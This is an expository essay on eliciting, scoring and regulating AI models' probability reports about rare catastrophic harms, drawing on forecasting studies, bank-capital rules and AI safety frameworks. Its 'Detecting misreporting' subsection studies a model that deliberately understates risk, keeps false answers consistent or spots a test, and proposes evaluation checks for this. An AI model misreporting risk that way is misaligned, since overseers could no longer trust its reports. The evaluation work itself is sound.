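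### Small probabilities

Simulations let researchers compare small stated probabilities with true ones. Lee and colleagues paused a city-building game at 30 points, ran it forward 1,000 times from each, and took the share of runs containing an event as its probability. They then showed 24 models a description of the city, named the scoring rule in the prompt, and asked about future events.

On 940 events with true probabilities of 5% or less, the true average was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overstated the probabilities by less. No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, although choosing that constant relies on knowing how the researchers selected the events. In FreeCiv, the true average was 2% and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

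The selection also makes the models look worse than they are. Suppose half of all events have a probability of 1% and half have 21%, and a model that can't tell them apart reports 11% for every one. The model is calibrated, but if we look only at the rarer events, it overstates their probability elevenfold. The FreeCiv results fit this explanation, because the models also understated the more likely events. The models may lack information about which events are rare and have no general tendency to exaggerate.

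These tests also don't cover the smallest risks. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 runs, and Lee and colleagues left events that never occurred out of the rare-event set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion for a model's own harmful outputs. One of its methods splits a rare output into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, five steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give 1 in 100,000. The paper also introduces proper scores designed for such small probabilities. These methods estimate what a model does without asking it.

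People can still ask models to forecast catastrophes, even though nobody could score the answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. More expensive models gave higher estimates. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the stated uncertainty, mostly by raising the upper end. Any agreement among the models may only reflect the published surveys and arguments they learned from.

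### Missing beliefs, poor expression and misreporting

A model may give a bad report about the tail because it lacks the relevant information, has the information but expresses it badly, or has a belief but reports something else. Each cause needs a different remedy, and several tests can help tell the causes apart.

When outcomes are known, people can check whether a simple conversion of the reports improves their score. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether cancer trials would reach completion. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from always giving the base rate. Fitting a curve that converts its answers to observed frequencies improved the score to 0.148, so the answers apparently contained useful information but were far too extreme. In repeated runs,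 the model also switched between 0 and 100% for about a fifth of the trials, which suggests uncertainty that no single answer expressed.

Such a conversion can't help if the reports barely vary with the true probabilities. On FreeCiv's mid-range events, the models' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for a simple base rate from other games. Missing information is the more likely explanation there.

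#### Looking for a better answer in the same model

Getting a better answer from the same model by another method also suggests that the model expresses its beliefs poorly. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible first word or number of its answer. Coverage at the 99% level rose from 64% to 90%, and the interval score improved by a fifth. At the 90% level, coverage rose but the interval score got worse.

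*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains small predictors on a model's internal activity, using the pinball loss, to estimate the quantiles of the answers the model would give if asked many times. However, the distribution of answers can be narrower than the belief behind it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for average reward can concentrate a model's outputs on a single answer. A predictor that learns to match those outputs will be overconfident too.

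Comparing a model before and after its training to follow instructions can show at which stage its forecasts got worse. In the simulated epidemics, Merrill and colleagues found that this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter version. A larger model was also worse apart from the effect of this training, so poor expression isn't the whole explanation.

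Sometimes a model recalls the relevant risk but leaves it out of its forecast. When Merrill and colleagues asked directly about past hyperinflations, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, but naming the subject didn't improve their forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)" when forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, but then followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

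A simple test of a model's reports about catastrophic risk doesn't require knowing any outcomes. People can ask for a 99% quantile in one conversation and for the probability of exceeding that figure in another. If the model gives 100 as its 99% quantile and then a 5% chance of a harm above 100, at least one answer misstates its belief. Such conflicts are plausible because, in the results above, models give intervals that are too narrow and overstate the chances of specific rare events.

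#### Detecting misreporting

Deliberate misreporting is the hardest cause to identify, because a capable system can keep its false answers consistent. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not detect such consistent misreporting. For example, a system would pass if it understated a risk and also acted as if the risk were low.

A more direct test is to change the consequences of a report. Evaluators can present the same evidence twice and say in one version that a reported risk above 1% will cancel the deployment. If the stated risk falls from 2% to 0.9% in that version, the consequences are affecting the report. If it doesn't fall, the model may be honest, may have recognized the test, or may understate the risk in both versions. Good scores on checkable questions don't show that a model is honest either, since a model that reports what its evaluators would conclude can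 earn the same scores.

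## What to ask for in a report on catastrophic risk

Bank regulators had to choose a risk statistic long before anyone had to choose one for AI. Banks must hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of their trading, and for years the international rules measured that risk with a 99% quantile. After banks' capital proved too small for their trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing the quantile with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases. According to *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, the committee published revised standards in January 2016.

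### From a quantile to expected shortfall

When a bank's required capital depends on the 99% quantile of its losses, the bank has a reason to take on risks beyond that quantile. It can sell insurance against an event with a probability of 0.5% and keep the premiums, and the possible payout need not change the quantile or the capital it must hold. The committee listed this incentive among the faults of the old rule.

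For a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% is 2.34 above it, so moving from 99% to 97.5% is not a relaxation. The two measures differ more when the tail is heavier. In the running example, the 99% quantile is 100 and expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% is 262.

The committee also proposed that each bank find the worst 12 months for its portfolio since at least 2005 and calculate its expected shortfall for a year like that. An AI developer could likewise report its figures for a period of determined attack as well as for ordinary use.

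But the committee kept quantiles for checking the banks' models. It proposed comparing each trading desk's daily results with its 97.5% and 99% quantiles over at least a year. Any desk that failed would have to use a standard formula. This leaves most of the tail unchecked, because neither quantile depends on the size of the losses beyond it.

### Can anyone check an expected shortfall?

Acerbi and Székely (2014) argued in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* that expected shortfall can be tested against outcomes, even though Gneiting had shown that it is not elicitable. Many people had concluded from Gneiting's result that nobody could check it this way, which would make it a strange basis for regulation. Acerbi and Székely replied that elicitability matters for selecting a model, not for testing one. They offered three tests of expected shortfall that make no assumption about the shape of the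 distribution, and found them more powerful than the standard Basel test of a quantile.

One simple test uses the loss from the joint score. Suppose a bank reports a 99% quantile $x$ and an expected shortfall $e$. After each outcome $y$, the regulator calculates

$$x+100\max(y-x,0)-e.$$

If the reported quantile and shortfall are both right, the average of this number is zero. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, show that a wrong quantile can only raise this average, so it can make the reported shortfall look too low but never too high. An average of zero or less therefore shows a regulator that the reported shortfall is high enough, even if the reported quantile is wrong.

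The test needs the quantile as well as the expected shortfall. *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Székely, 2017) defines a test more narrowly, as one that uses only the reported statistic and the outcome. Under that definition, neither expected shortfall nor variance can be tested. The dispute is therefore about whether the bank also reports its quantile, which it can easily do.

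A shortage of data is a more serious obstacle. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* reports that checking expected shortfall requires much more data than checking a quantile with the same certainty, though it still concludes that expected shortfall is the best of the measures it compares. In the running example, even with data from 10,000 independent deployments, an estimate of the shortfall of 550 would have a standard error of about 63.

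### Testing one forecaster or comparing two

A regulator may want to test whether a forecaster meets a standard, or compare two forecasters to see which is better. According to Fissler and Hoga (2021) in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts Using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, testing requires the statistic to be identifiable, and comparison requires it to be elicitable. A statistic is identifiable if some formula averages to zero only when the reported value is true.

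Nolde and Ziegel argue that regulators rely too much on the first kind of test. It assumes the bank's model is correct unless there is enough evidence against it, so a bank can pass because there is little evidence. A bank passes the Basel test of the 99% quantile if no more than four losses in 250 days exceed its reported quantile. A bank whose losses exceed that quantile on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still passes about 44% of the time. Such tests can also fail to reward a bank for using more information, since a crude model and a refined one can both pass.

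They recommend adding a comparison in which the regulator scores the bank's model and a standard model on the same days, using a strictly consistent score. The bank passes if its model is significantly better and fails if it is significantly worse. Anything in between calls for further examination, so a bank with little data can no longer pass by default.

This choice matters even more for AI, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose a developer puts the probability of a harm of 1,000 at 1 in 10,000 per deployment when it is really 1 in 200. There is a 61% chance that 100 deployments pass without such a harm, in which case no test that presumes the developer's figure correct will reject it. If the regulator instead presumes a reference figure of 1 in 200, the developer needs about 600 independent deployments without such a harm to reject it at the usual 5% level. Few records of severe AI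 harm will contain enough evidence to reject either figure, so the presumption will often decide the result.

### The case for median shortfall

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, avoid the problem by taking the median of the worst cases, which they call "median shortfall", instead of the mean. The median of the worst 1% is the 99.5% quantile, so the pinball loss elicits it. They prove that among risk measures satisfying five axioms, only quantiles and the mean are elicitable. One axiom is that if one loss is never smaller than another, it must not count as less risky. Since the mean gives little information about the tail, they recommend median shortfall for bank capital.

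They also argue that median shortfall depends less on the choice of model than expected shortfall does. They fitted two models to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 2012, one with normally distributed shocks and one with heavier-tailed shocks, and used them to estimate the risk of a million-dollar portfolio. At the 97.5% level, switching to the heavier-tailed model raised expected shortfall by $2,104, to $22,690, but raised median shortfall by only $1,111, to $20,826. They consider such stability essential for rules that regulators must enforce consistently.

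For catastrophic risk, that stability can hide the disagreement people most need to know about. If two plausible models differ on the size of a disaster, a statistic that is nearly the same under both makes the risk look better understood than it is. The median is also not always stable. In the running example, the worst 1% is split evenly between harms of 100 and 1,000, so the median shortfall is 100 if we take the lowest valid value. Raising the probability of the largest harm from 0.5% to 0.51% moves the median shortfall to 1,000, while expected shortfall rises only from 550 to 559. Kou and Peng's proof of robustness excludes distributions with a gap at the relevant level, but forecasts of rare disasters may well have one.

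Median shortfall can also miss risks that build up across deployments. Suppose each of two independent deployments has a 0.4% chance of causing a harm of 1,000 and otherwise causes none. Median shortfall over the worst 1% is 0 for each deployment but 1,000 for the two together. Expected shortfall is 400 for each and 800 for the two together. Kou and Peng reply that the quantile of a combined loss doesn't exceed the sum of the separate quantiles unless tails are extremely heavy. Their result applies to smooth tails, such as those of asset returns, and doesn't cover a harm that either happens or doesn't.

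They also imagine a person who might be hit by a car while walking down the street. If we count death as an infinite loss, the expected shortfall of a walk is infinite, and the person should never go out. This is a good objection to treating any harm as infinite. A report on AI risk can avoid the problem by counting deaths and money separately, each with a finite maximum.

### What AI rules and safety frameworks request

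Existing AI rules and company frameworks mostly define the harm they are concerned with and leave its probability to qualitative judgment.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents that happen in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't set a probability at which a risk becomes material or require developers to estimate a risk's probability.

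The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models are to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They may give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact, or in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

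OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the framework, OpenAI assessed whether a model had reached certain capabilities and whether safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, but the framework did not specify what probability would be low enough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 described several of its critical capabilities by whether they would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a mean, but the framework gave no figure for it. Developers revise these frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

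| Document | Harm threshold | Probability | Severity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None required | None required |
| EU Code of Practice | No single figure | Required, but words are enough | Required, but words are enough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Qualitative | Only the threshold |
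| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe", without a figure | Qualitative | Qualitative |

Published assessments have used similar language. Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader could take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. No outcome could show that either reading was wrong, and a scoring rule could not reward the developer for choosing the phrase honestly.

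### A reporting form

The EU code already permits numbers, so developers could adopt a more precise form without a change in the law. The form below includes only statistics that scoring rules can elicit, individually or jointly. The answers, in millions of dollars, are those of a system with the beliefs in the running example.

| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that harm reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 | 0.10, 0.02 and 0.005 |
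| Average harm above 100, counting smaller harms as zero | 4.5 |
| 99% quantile, and expected shortfall over the worst 1% | 100 and 550 |
| Probability that each of two deployments causes a harm of 1,000 or more | 0.000025 if the system is sure of the rate |

The form has to specify in advance which deployment or period it covers, which harms count, who will measure them and what precautions people will take. Otherwise, two developers could give different numbers because they answered different questions.

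The report should give **the probability that harm reaches each of several fixed levels**. The authority that receives the report chooses the levels, so every developer answers the same question, and it can include a legal threshold among them. SB 53 refers to damage of more than $1 billion, but in the running example the probability of that is zero because the largest harm is exactly $1 billion. Asking whether harm "reaches" a level avoids this problem. The levels should also extend well beyond the one that triggers a legal duty, since otherwise a developer need not distinguish a billion-dollar accident from a far larger one.

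**Average harm above a threshold.** This average depends on how far harm might go beyond the highest level asked about, which the probabilities don't show even for several levels. Averages can also be added across deployments, unlike probabilities and quantiles. If 20 deployments each have an average of 4.5, the expected total is 90, whether or not the deployments share a flaw.

**A quantile with its expected shortfall** adjusts to each deployment's own worst 1%, whereas a fixed threshold that is extreme for a small deployment may be routine for a large one. The shortfall also helps in deciding how much insurance a developer should carry. The method for dividing up risk in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* can split the shortfall by cause. If the harm of 1,000 would come from a cyberattack and the harm of 100 from a data leak, the cyberattack accounts for 500 of the 550 shortfall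 and the leak for 50.

**Two incidents as well as one.** The last line of the form, the probability of an incident in both deployments, shows how sure the system is of the failure rate. A system certain that the rate is 1 in 200 would answer 0.000025, the square of 0.005. A system that thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 100 would answer 0.00005, twice as much, though its other answers could be identical. The form must say whether both deployments use the same version of the model. Incentives are very weak for numbers this small, so the form should ask the same question about harms of 10 or more, which people could realistically observe.

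Readers can also check the lines against one another before any outcome is known. In the running example, the quantile equals the threshold in the second line, so the shortfall must be $100+100\times4.5=550$. With any other threshold, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the shortfall. The probability of two incidents can't exceed the probability of one. If the probability of two is less than the square of the probability of one, the system must expect the first incident to make a second less likely, perhaps because people would fix the fault, and the developer should explain why.

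### Requests to leave out

Variance is a poor request on its own, partly because no score can elicit it alone and partly because very different risks can have the same variance. The running example has a variance of about 5,105. An even chance of no harm or a harm of 143 has about the same variance, but its average harm is nearly ten times as high and it has no possibility of a billion-dollar disaster. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* adds that variance treats good and bad surprises alike.

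A probability for a named level of harm is more informative than a worst case, and it can be scored. A careful system asked for the worst case may never rule out human extinction completely, so it would give the same answer for a chatbot and for a model that controls a power grid. A less careful system can leave out any disaster it considers sufficiently unlikely, and no finite set of questions gives it a dependable incentive to report such disasters.

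The tail index has the same problem with incentives. It also only makes sense if harm can grow without limit, but the world's people and property are finite. Within that limit, the probabilities of harms of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 show how quickly the tail falls without assuming a power law.

### The case against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is past experience, as with car accidents, but human extinction from AI has no close precedent. The second is a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the size of asteroids relates to how often they strike, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and its control. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely.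 In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from 0.25% to 12%.

A good track record doesn't solve this, they argue, because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster is ahead.

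That calculation has the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%. Roughly 100,000 questions are then enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of those affect the comparison. Evaluators could plausibly collect 1,000 questions about minor AI incidents but not about catastrophes, so the objection still holds for the most severe lines of the form.

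Under the log score, an uncertain forecaster's best report is the average of the probabilities it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If it thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, it should report about 5%. The essay also suggests reporting the high end of the range, because the log score penalizes underestimates so severely, but that gives a worse expected score than reporting the average.

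Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest objection is that governments owe people a justification for restricting what they may do, and writing a guess as a percentage doesn't provide one. They favor forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check, and they want published forecasts to include an explanation of their methods and evidence. A reporting form can meet that demand by requiring a short note beside each number on whether it is based on recorded incidents, tests, a model or judgment.

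#### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026), Lohn objects that a single probability doesn't show how little anyone knows. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the evidence directly supports a star on 1 side in 6, which Lohn calls the Belief. It allows a star on as many as 4 in 6, the Plausibility. The gap between the two measures ignorance. A probability estimate based on the three known sides would be 1 in 3, which doesn't show that gap.

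For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two, so a split of 25%, 75% and 0% gives the same 25% probability as a split of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Policymakers would surely want to know whether the expert knows the odds, as in the first split, or knows almost nothing, as in the second.

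These measures also have problems. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results. Incentives don't help either, because no score based on a single outcome can reveal how unsure an expert is of a probability.

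Asking for the probability of two incidents reveals part of what Lohn wants to know. Suppose each unseen side of the die independently has a 1 in 3 chance of bearing a star. The probability of a star on one roll is 1 in 3, the same as for a die known to have two stars. But the probability of two stars in two rolls is 13% for the partly unseen die and 11% for the known one. Lohn also recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add questions about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe. Those answers belong beside the probabilities on the form, even though no score can reward them.

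#### What rough numbers are good for

Using words instead of a probability leaves the uncertainty in place and makes disagreements harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% probability of doom as a sign of optimism. They would call someone an optimist only at about a thousandth of that figure, a difference nobody would have noticed if she hadn't given a number.

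A wide range of estimates can also be precise enough for a decision. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, every estimate in the experts' range of 0.25% to 12% supports it. The range matters when it includes the cut-off, such as 5%. The uncertainty is then a reason to look for more evidence and doesn't automatically favor either side. A commenter on the essay makes this point, asking how it can justify confidence that restricting AI development would increase the risk if the risk is so hard to estimate.

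People can also check numerical estimates against outcomes and correct them. Suppose a developer's form gives a 10% chance that harm reaches 10, and 40 of its next 200 deployments cause that much harm instead of the expected 20. The record shows that the 10% estimate was too low, so the developer has reason to re-examine its 0.5% estimate for a harm of 1,000, though the record doesn't show how much to change it. If the developer had called both risks "low", it could have kept the same wording after all 40 incidents.
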